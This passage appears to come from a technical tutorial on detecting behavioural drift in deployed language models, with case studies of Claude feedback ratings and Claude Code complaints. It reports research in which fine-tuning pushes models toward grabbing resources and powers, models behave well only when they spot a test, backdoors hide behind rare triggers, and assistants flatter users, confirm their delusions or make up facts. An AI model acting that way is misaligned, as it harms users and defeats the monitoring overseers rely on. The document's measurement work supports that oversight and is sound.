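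If the provider has kept the old version of the whole deployed system, it can run the old and new versions on the same day, with the same judge and servers, on current requests as well as old ones. In the third case, when the app launch coincided with the warmer system prompt, sending the baseline month's requests to the new system would raise the flagged rate from 2.5% to 2.8%. Sending the current month's requests to the old system would give 4.3%, compared with the 5.2% that users got. The differences of 0.3 and 0.9 points are the behaviour effects at the baseline and current task shares. The analyst doesn't need task labels to get them, and harder requests under the same label can't distort them, since both versions answer the same requests.

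### A changed default answer that looked like lost ability

The best-known study of this kind shows how much the choice of prompts matters. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime. The first version of the paper, from July, used 500 numbers, all prime. The final version, from October, added 500 composite numbers.

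| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version: 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Final version: 500 primes, 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, concluded that GPT-4's fall from 97.6% to 2.4% came from a change in its default guess, though many readers had taken it as the loss of an ability. The right answer to every question in the original test was "yes", so they asked the same models about 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that none of the four versions really checked for divisors.

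The final figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If GPT-4's accuracy on primes was the same as in the July figures, its accuracy on composites must have risen from about 70% in the March version to almost 100% in the June version. The June version's overall score of 51.1% is close to what a system would get by giving the same answer every time. But the March version's 84.0% is well above that, so its answers depended on the number it was given. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise as composite.

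A scoring rule can mislead in a similar way. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had become worse at following the instruction to return only code, and put formatting marks around it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share rose from 52% to 70%, because GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems.

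A probe set keeps the task mix constant, but the analyst still chooses that mix. A set containing only prime numbers, for example, doesn't test how the model handles composite numbers. A probe set for unfounded agreement should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Otherwise, an assistant that began to contradict everybody would appear to have improved.

### Comparing replies in pairs

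When the same prompt goes to both versions, the analyst can compare the two replies directly instead of comparing two averages. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which reviewers flag only the new version's reply, and $c$ the share on which they flag only the old one's. The flagged rate changes by $b-c$. To detect that change with 80% power at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[b+c-(b-c)^2\bigr]}{(b-c)^2}$$

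prompts. Suppose the flagged rate on advice rises from 10% to 13%, with $b$ at 5% and $c$ at 2%. The formula gives about 600 prompts, whereas a comparison of two separate samples needed 1,770 advice interactions in each. Showing that the rise exceeds a minimum of 2 points takes about 5,400 prompts instead of 16,000 interactions per window.

Pairing helps because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a flagged reply. In separate samples, one period may contain more of those prompts by chance, which adds noise. If every advice prompt had the same 10% chance of a flag before the edit and the same 13% chance after it, pairing would not help.

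Chen and colleagues' results on a US medical licensing exam show the benefit of comparing versions on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Both versions gave the same answers to the other 87.8% of questions, so those questions can't contribute to the difference in accuracy, and a paired test would need less than half as many questions as a comparison of separate samples. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so its average doesn't show the many changes in both directions.

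### Testing a system against itself

Some answers change without any update to the model. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to GPT-4o-mini 20 or 30 times at temperature zero, the setting that should make replies least random. On average, the number of different replies was 24% of the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every reply was different. Any change in wording counts as a different reply, so these figures overstate changes in behaviour.

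A *null test* measures this noise by comparing two sets of replies from the same version, so any difference between them is due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran a simple one with an opinion survey, giving it twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance explains.

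Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combines a null test with drift of known strength. The method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Kaplan writes 30 questions, called *stems*, about one kind of behaviour, such as whether the model accepts being shut down. A language model supplies six phrasings of each, which makes 180 probes. Phrasings of one stem tend to get similar answers, so the statistics treat the stem as the independent unit.
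2. Every version of the model answers every probe twice, which provides the null test. A separate model classifies the replies as aligned or not.
3. Kaplan fine-tunes the model on 6,000 medical questions, some with correct answers and some with subtly harmful ones. The share of harmful answers sets the strength of the drift.
4. The comparison is with a model fine-tuned on correct answers only, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. In one model, training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.
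5. The smallest drift that the probes would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many stems.

Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On probes about self-interest, which offer the model resources or powers beyond what its task needs, the null test gave a significant difference in 2 of 40 cases, as expected at the 5% level. With reasoning switched on, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 30 stems were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points. Llama, and Qwen with reasoning off, gave more variable answers, so the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

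The drift would not have been visible in an overall score. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful advice reduced the overall aligned rate by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but the aligned rate for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### Drift that appears only without reasoning

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, or answer directly. Kaplan ran the same fine-tuned models both ways. The table shows the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

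| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but its aligned rate was 30 points lower with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, reduced the drift at that level from 21 points to 5.

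The model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence over the answer.

For users who always have reasoning on, the behaviour that the probes measured had not detectably drifted at 75%. But providers change this setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and such a change could make the drift appear in the replies. A provider should run its probes at every reasoning setting that users can get. Kaplan trained most of the versions only once and caused the drift deliberately, so it is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in large commercial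 models.

### A test that can stop at any time

The sample sizes above assume that the analyst decides in advance how many prompts to send. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, remove that requirement with the kind of betting that also underlies the alarms in the previous section. Each prompt goes to a baseline version and the current one, and a scoring program gives the replies scores $s_t$ and $s'_t$ between 0 and 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two versions differ. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each prompt multiplies it by

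$$\frac{1+\phi(s_t)-\phi(s'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The test reports a change when the money reaches 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however many prompts the analyst sends and however often they check. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ removes any average profit from a difference that small.

Choosing the tolerance takes some care because it is not in percentage points. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring the difference between two variants that an auditor would accept. For toxicity, they compared two sets of sampling settings on the open model Llama 3, which gave a tolerance of 0.0038. For translation, they compared simple prompts with prompts that included worked examples, which gave 0.0072.

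They then fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. False alarms stayed below 5%. With the translation tolerance, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better multilingual model after 100 prompts in nearly every run. Detecting the 3-point rise on advice, with $b$ at 5% and $c$ at 2%, would take about 450 prompts on average with ideal bets at zero tolerance. A real network needs more because it has to learn the bets first.

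Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. Like any overall score, it can also miss changes on different tasks that cancel each other out, so a provider should run it separately for each task.

### A reversal under an unchanged name

Outsiders usually can't run an old version of a commercial model, so they have to compare new replies with stored results. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* with 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and a fixed version of GPT-5 scored the replies. They queried ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August and October 2025, using the same model name both times.

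In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was roughly ten times as common and intense as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between those dates, so the judge or the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal. However, only the opening prompts were fixed. The simulated user responded to each reply, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. The sample of 14 conversations was also small.

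Probes can also reach a different system from the one people use. In the study, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high on harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating the app's behaviour. A provider should send its probes through the same app, settings and servers as its users' requests.

### What probes miss

Probe sets become less useful over time. A set written before the phone app launched would contain few personal questions, so its results would stay steady even as advice grew to 30% of the work. If the prompts become public, later models may train on them. A provider can replace part of the set every few months, run the new prompts on the current system immediately, and compare results from two dates using only the prompts run on both.

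Short probes also miss faults that arise late in a conversation or when a user resumes an old session. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the app, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which covers 19 people who reported psychological harm, found that chatbots described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. If a faulty server handles 1% of requests, a run of 600 prompts reaches it only about six times. Anthropic's tests missed faults in Claude Code in early 2026.

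A model may also recognise a probe as a test and behave differently. Two judge models rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled tests. Answers to the most test-like self-interest stems drifted no less than answers to the others, which is some reassurance that the probes can detect accidental drift. A model that deliberately behaves well in tests could still pass. Replayed requests are harder to recognise as tests because real users wrote them.

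Replaying stored prompts raises a privacy problem, since people who asked about a quarrel or an illness may not have agreed to let the provider keep the request for years. The provider can ask for consent, limit how long it stores requests and delete them when users ask. It then has to remove each deleted prompt from both sides of the comparison. Removing names and other details reduces the risk, but it can also change the reply. In Nicholson's experiment, small changes in wording raised the share of different replies at temperature zero from 24% to 57%. The provider should therefore send the edited prompt to both versions of the model, and never compare a reply to the edited prompt with a reply to the original. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deploying language models, treats the exposure of private data as a fixed limit that better performance can't justify exceeding.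 Such a limit would keep some requests out of the probe set even if they were useful.

### When live monitoring and probes disagree

The analyst can now combine the alarm for a task with the probe result for the same task.

| Live alarm | Probes | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changed | Behavioural drift | Find the system change that caused it by testing earlier versions and settings |
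| Yes | Steady | Harder requests under the same label, or drift that the probes miss | Run current requests on the old and new versions, including long sessions |
| No | Changed | Drift that affects few users so far, that easier requests offset, or that live monitoring has too little data to detect | Check that the probes use the same settings as users, then score more live interactions like the affected prompts |
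| No | Steady | No change large enough for either method to detect | State how large a change could still be present |

A "steady" result should be reported with a confidence interval. If 600 paired advice prompts show no average change in the flag rate, and the two versions' flags differ on 7% of the prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. A 3-point drift on those prompts is therefore unlikely, but a 1-point drift is still possible.

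When the alarm sounds and the probes stay steady, the analyst should compare the old and new versions on a random sample of current requests, not just those with flagged replies. Replies vary by chance, so requests whose replies were flagged once will get fewer flags on a second run, even from the same version. Using only those requests would therefore make the old version look better than it was. If both versions had a flag rate near 13% on a random sample of advice requests from the week of the alarm, that would mean the requests had become harder. A rate near 10% from the old version and 13% from the new one would suggest that the system had changed.

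## A case: disempowerment ratings in Claude feedback, 2024 to 2025

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions reported that a worrying kind of conversation with Claude had become more common over the previous year. The topics people brought to Claude had also changed, so the researchers had to work out how much of the rise came from that change.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements they don't really hold, or act against their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were plotting against them. In others, it wrote messages to users' partners, which the users seem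 to have sent word for word.

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also rated factors that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability.

These ratings reflect users' behaviour as well as Claude's. The belief scale depends mainly on Claude's replies, but the other two depend heavily on the user. For example, a conversation counts as severe on the action scale if the user hands over many decisions. If more people asked "what should I do?", the ratings could rise even if Claude answered as it always had. Longer conversations could have the same effect, because mild flattery counts as moderate once it continues over many messages.

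### A rise over fourteen months

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so for the historical analysis Sharma and colleagues used conversations that people had shared by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,900 from each month except the last, which had 6,475.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Ratings rose on all three scales. Moderate vulnerability also became much more common, reaching about 4% of conversations by November. Signs that users had actually adopted a false belief peaked at about 1% in August and then partly declined.

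The same models did the rating every month, using the same prompts, so a change of judge can't explain the trend. Chance can't explain it either, because at a rate of 5% it would typically move a full month's figure by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Could a change of topics explain it?

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study a separate random sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. Rates of moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. They were about 8% for relationships and lifestyle (a chart description from Anthropic gives about 9.5%), about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software, which made up about 40% of conversations.

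The rate across all topics was at most about 1.9%. If 10% of all conversations shifted from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

In the feedback data, software's share fell and the shares of all six of the highest-risk topics grew, so the change in topics probably contributed to the rise. Sharma and colleagues argue that it can't explain all of it, because the rate also rose within the high-risk topics. But their main graph for this claim pools the six topics, so a shift among them could still have caused that increase. For example, if the rate stayed at 8% for relationships and 5% for health, and relationships grew from half to four fifths of a pool of the two, the pooled rate would rise from 6.5% to 7.4%.

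Personal topics do differ this much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Data in the study's appendix largely resolve this objection. The appendix plots the six topics separately. For 20 topics, it also gives the correlation between each topic's monthly share of conversations and its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation is 0.92 for mental health and 0.83 for personal relationships. Because both topics' shares were growing, these correlations mean that their rates tended to rise too.

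For software, the correlation between share and rate is −0.92, so as its share shrank, its rate also tended to rise. A shift from software to personal topics would not produce a rise within software. Anthropic also says the direction of the trend was consistent across topics.

These correlations don't show how large each rise was, since a rate that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% can correlate with time as strongly as one that goes from 1% to 10%. One conversation can also count towards several topics, so the five most common topics in the December sample add up to about 135%. If a programmer asks for help with a bug and then talks about a breakup, the conversation may count as both software and relationships. More conversations like that would raise the rate for software.

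Changed topic shares are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole rise, but nobody has published how much of it they explain. In ordinary Claude.ai traffic, Anthropic found that computing tasks fell from 40% of conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Even if all six points had gone to relationships, the overall rate would have risen by only about half a point at December's rates. The topic mix among people who give feedback may have changed more.

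### Who clicks the button

People who rate a conversation are not a random sample of users. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, Sharma and colleagues' screening model kept about 22% as possibly relevant, compared with 7% of the random December sample. This suggests that personal or sensitive conversations are about three times as common in feedback.

This difference could create a trend only if it changed over time, and there is reason to think it did. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures such as broken code. Conversations with disempowerment potential would then make up a larger share of the feedback, even if their number had not changed.

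Their monthly figures allow an estimate of this effect. The thumbs-up share of ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Suppose this rise came only from fewer complaints about failures, and none of the lost complaints came from conversations with disempowerment potential. For every 100 ratings in October 2024, there would be about 90 in October 2025, with the same number of those conversations among them, so a rate of 4% would become 4.4%.

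Lost complaints alone would therefore raise the rate by only about a tenth. However, the people who click thumbs-up may also have changed. For example, programmers might stop praising working code once they come to expect it. The ratings don't record people who chose not to click.

### Explanations that the data can't separate

The rise steepened around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues point out that it continued for several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that the new models were the main cause, since users may need weeks to notice that a new model is more agreeable and to change what they ask it.

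Anthropic reports that in tests with constructed scenarios, its 4.5 models, the newest at the end of 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. This makes it less likely that the newest models were behaving worse. But it doesn't help explain what happened in June, which would require comparing Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 with the models they replaced.

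The growth in vulnerability has several possible explanations. Users' lives may have become harder, although Sharma and colleagues doubt this would produce such a clear trend in a year. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to use Claude or rate its replies. Transcripts would look the same in each case, because the judge can detect vulnerability only if the user reveals it.

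Users also changed how they worked with Claude. Anthropic found that the share of ordinary conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The rise appeared across many occupations, so a change in tasks did not cause it. It also remained when Anthropic relabelled the August data with an older judge model.

More delegation could raise ratings on the action scale without any change in Claude. But Anthropic found that the delegated share had fallen back to 32% by November, when disempowerment potential was still high, so delegation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

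### When behaviour changes the mix

The explanations above are connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new model may change who uses Claude, who gives feedback and how people behave in conversation. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If people like an agreeable model, they may return with more personal questions and reveal more about themselves.

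The invented assistant illustrates how this affects a decomposition. Suppose an edit to its system prompt makes its replies warmer and raises the flagged rate on advice from 10% to 13%. Users enjoy the warmer replies, and over the next three months advice grows from 10% to 20% of interactions.

| Task | Before the edit | Just after the edit | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% × 1% = 0.60% | 60% × 1% = 0.60% | 50% × 1% = 0.50% |
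| Writing | 30% × 3% = 0.90% | 30% × 3% = 0.90% | 30% × 3% = 0.90% |
| Advice | 10% × 10% = 1.00% | 10% × 13% = 1.30% | 20% × 13% = 2.60% |
| Overall | 2.50% | 2.80% | 4.00% |

At baseline task shares, the 1.5-point rise splits into a behaviour effect of 0.3 points and a mix effect of 1.2. The arithmetic is correct, but the edit caused both effects, because it also changed the task shares. An analyst would therefore be wrong to conclude that four fifths of the rise had nothing to do with the assistant.

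Users' ratings can also influence the model. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said that one ChatGPT update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal. OpenAI thought this had probably made the model more agreeable.

Sharma and colleagues tested for a similar effect at Anthropic. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. This suggests that training with the preference model would not make Claude much more or less disempowering, though the prompts were not typical of real use.

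### What would narrow the answer

The simplest next step is to split the feedback by model version. If the rate kept rising among conversations with the same version, a new model could not have directly caused that part of the rise. Anthropic would also have to check that the system prompt had stayed the same.

Replaying requests from late 2024 on the later models would test behaviour more directly. The existing scales don't suit this because they rate whole conversations, including what the user does. But Sharma and colleagues also built a grader that judges only Claude's final reply, for example on whether it confirms a false belief or gives the decision back to the user. They describe it as noisy, so a replay would need many requests. If the grader flagged the new model's reply but not the old model's on 2% of requests, and the reverse on 1%, detecting the difference would take about 2,300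 requests.

In a related test, Anthropic had newer models continue older feedback conversations as though the earlier replies were their own. On a broad set of conversations that might contain sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. This measures how well a model corrects earlier sycophantic replies, not how often it would write such replies itself. In a later version of the test, Anthropic used only conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. That selection favours the new model, for the same reason that replaying only flagged requests favours the old one. A fair test of drift would use a random sample of opening requests.

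Following the same users over time would show whether existing users' conversations changed or new users brought different ones. People may confide more as they get used to Claude, so the analyst should compare groups at the same stage, such as users in their third month in early 2025 and users in their third month in late 2025. People share feedback conversations anonymously, so following users may require data that Anthropic collects for the purpose.

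Standardising the monthly rates by topic would show how much of the rise remains when the mix of topics is held constant. Each conversation would first need to be assigned to one main topic, or to a category for its combination of topics, so that the shares add up to 100%. Standardising by vulnerability as well would show whether the rate also rose among users who revealed similar problems.

The second adjustment, for vulnerability, removes part of the model's own effect if a warmer model encourages people to confide in it. Judging vulnerability from the opening message alone reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because earlier conversations may affect how much a person reveals in the next one.

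For future releases, a provider can measure the feedback loop by giving a random half of users the new version and leaving the rest on the old one for several months. The difference in overall rates would then include any change the new version causes in what people ask. Replaying the same requests on both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the replies alone.

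## A case: complaints about Claude Code in early 2026

In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic later confirmed three faults in the product. But in the most detailed evidence from a user, most of the decline came before the first fault, so something else must have caused it.

### One user's logs

Ben Vanik, a programmer, had Claude analyse his logs of its work and posted the result as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on GitHub on 2 April with the same analysis, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (the model reading, editing or searching files, or running commands) between 30 January and 1 April.

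| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

All four measures got worse in both later periods, but the baseline is small. Vanik writes that Claude had deleted his January logs, so the "good" period covers only two weeks. The 72 edits to unread files in that period were 6.2% of all its edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,400 in the next period.

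The February logs also look incomplete. The report counts 5,608 prompts from the user that month but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally produces at least one request. Its claim that requests rose 80-fold in March is therefore unreliable.

### Estimating the length of hidden thinking

The report attributes the decline to shorter "thinking", the reasoning that Claude writes before it acts. Between 5 and 12 March, this text gradually disappeared from the logs. Each block of thinking still came with a signature, a string of characters that is usually longer when the text is longer. In 7,146 blocks that had both the text and a signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.97, so the report uses the signature to estimate the length of the missing text. For example, it estimates that a signature of 1,464 characters corresponds to 553 characters of thinking.

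The median block estimated by this method fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The estimate was about 600 after the text disappeared.

Anyone with the logs could measure the large fall in February directly, without the conversion, because the text was still visible then. The March estimate relies on the conversion, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the relation between signatures and text stayed the same. The report also says that quality fell precisely when the text was hidden, but its own estimates barely changed at that point.

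A median per block can also mislead. If the model starts to think briefly at many more steps, the median falls even if it thinks just as much over a whole task.

### Could different work explain the fall?

Vanik's work changed over the same months. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, a compiler project. In early March he expanded to ten projects, with five to more than ten sessions running at a time. The report compares the periods without separating projects or kinds of work.

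The tool-call figures come from four of those projects, including Bureau, a system for running many agents together. If February's work covered only two parts of IREE, at least two of the four projects have no February baseline and so don't meet the condition of overlap. Bureau alone accounted for about a third of the four projects' requests in March.

The number of reads per edit depends heavily on the kind of work. Suppose that changing unfamiliar code takes 12 reads per edit and routine building takes 2. The overall ratio is the average of these two figures, weighted by each kind's share of edits. It is 6.6 if 46% of edits are to unfamiliar code, and 2.8 if 8% are. The total number of edits grew so much that, on these assumptions, edits to unfamiliar code would still have risen from about 38 a day to 50, while routine edits grew much faster.

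But the expansion to ten projects came too late to explain most of the fall. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, when Vanik was still working on two parts of IREE. The work within those two parts may have changed, for example from studying existing code to writing new code, but the report includes no data on this.

The measures differ in how much a change of work could distort them:

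| Measure | Exposure to a change of work |
|---|---|
| Requests, tokens and cost | Very high, because more sessions increase all three |
| Reads per edit | High, because unfamiliar code needs more reading |
| Share of changes that write a whole file (4.9% to 10.0%) | High, because new projects need new files |
| Words in the user's prompts, such as "commit" (down 58%) | High, and they also depend on the user's mood and habits |
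| Visible changes of mind | Moderate, because harder problems cause more of them |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | Low, because reading a file before changing it is good practice in any project |
| Breaches of the project's written coding rules | Low, as long as the rules stay the same |

The rise in edits to unread files is therefore the report's strongest evidence of drift. If a change of work explains the whole rise, then even under the old behaviour, some kind of work must have had at least 33.7% of its edits made to unread files, and that work can have supplied at most 18% of the baseline edits. This is possible, since a model may edit a file that it wrote itself or that another agent read for it, but a change of work is less likely to explain this rise than to explain the shift in reads per edit. The report gives no counts for breaches of the coding rules, which would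 have been similarly useful.

The report's most striking figure is much weaker evidence. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the model to keep working fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour he saw in March, so it may not have fired earlier only because it did not yet exist. He could check by searching the February transcripts for the same phrases. The totals also need checking, because the report's counts by category add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176.

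### How to redo the comparison

Anyone with the logs could make a fairer comparison in five steps:

1. Sort the sessions by project and kind of work, using only the user's opening request, since the tool calls are the behaviour under test.
2. Count every read and edit, including those made through shell commands and those made by *subagents*, extra copies of the model that a session starts for part of a job. Subagents made 26% of March requests.
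3. Compare February and March within each group, and set aside projects that appear in only one period.
4. Combine the groups with constant weights. For reads per edit, these are shares of edits, not of sessions.
5. Estimate the noise by resampling whole days of work, because edits in one session are not independent.

The groups could still differ in difficulty, as they could with any task label. Vanik could avoid this by restoring the code as it stood in February and replaying the February requests on old and new versions of Claude Code, if the old versions still run. The logs don't record whether the finished code worked, so a replay should also include the project's own tests.

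### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, posted the same reply on GitHub and Hacker News (as bcherny). He said the setting that hid the model's thinking affected only the display and latency. The display had used summaries of the thinking, so the "thinking" in older logs may have been a summary too. If so, shorter text could partly reflect shorter summaries.

He also named two changes that could have reduced thinking. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 began to use *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to think instead of having a set budget. On 3 March, its default effort fell to medium. He attributed the complaint mainly to the default effort and advised users who wanted more thinking to set effort to high.

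The change in default effort can't explain the February fall, because it came later. It may not explain the March fall in these logs either. A commenter in the same discussion wrote that the person who made the complaint had already set every suggested option to its maximum. If that was true throughout March, the new default never applied to the sessions in these logs.

Adaptive thinking fits the timing better. Another user sent Cherny five bad transcripts, and Cherny found that every request in them had used high effort. The model had not reasoned at all in the turns where it made things up, including a software version and part of a code identifier, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to allow too little reasoning on some turns, and suggested turning it off.

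Five transcripts that a user picked because they went wrong can't show how often the model is right without reasoning. The same user then turned adaptive thinking off and still got poor results, while another user reported a large improvement. A better test would be to send the same requests with adaptive thinking on and off, at the same effort level.

### The confirmed faults and the weekly series

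On 23 April, Anthropic published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It had traced the complaints to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic wanted to shorten long waits that made the program look frozen. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug removed the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Anthropic had meant to clear old thinking once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.
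- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final reply. In one evaluation, this cost both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 3%.

All three count as behavioural drift. The table shows Vanik's weekly series alongside these faults, the changes Cherny named and some entries from Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of changes to each version of Claude Code.

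| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes to the system |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Claude Code steers the model from shell commands to file tools (28 January) |
| 2 February | 6.3 | More steering to file tools (4 February); Opus 4.6 arrives, and Claude starts recording and recalling memories automatically (5 February) |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default (9 February) |
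| 16 February | 2.8 | Sonnet 4.6 arrives (17 February) |
| 23 February | 3.2 | – |
| 2 March | 2.5 | **Default effort falls to medium (4 March)** |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Some plans, including Max, get a much longer context by default (13 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 | – |
| 23 March | 2.0 | **The bug starts removing earlier reasoning (26 March)** |
| 30 March | 1.6 | – |

The confirmed faults are in bold. The first week's figure comes from only three days, so it is safer to start the comparison on 2 February. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 to 2.8 between then and the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first confirmed fault. The length instruction can't have affected the series, because the logs end on 1 April.

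The further fall in March is consistent with lower effort, but Vanik expanded to ten projects at about the same time, and the weekly totals can't separate the two explanations. InfoQ noted that the symptoms in the complaint closely match the three causes Anthropic gave, but that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim in the complaint.

The cause of the February fall is unknown. Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause, though Anthropic did not list it among the three faults. The baseline also mixes several versions of the system, because Anthropic introduced both Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking partway through it.

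The steering towards file tools could have changed the ratio without any change in how much the model read. Suppose the model reads 100 files, 40 of them through shell commands, and makes 20 edits, 10 of them through shell commands. Counting only file-tool calls gives 60 reads and 10 edits, or 6 reads per edit. If the model does the same work entirely with file tools, the ratio falls to 5. Recorded memories and a longer context window could also reduce the need to read a file twice. Fewer reads can also be an improvement, as when Anthropic fixed a fault on 16 April that had made the model reread files it had just edited.

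### Why detection took weeks

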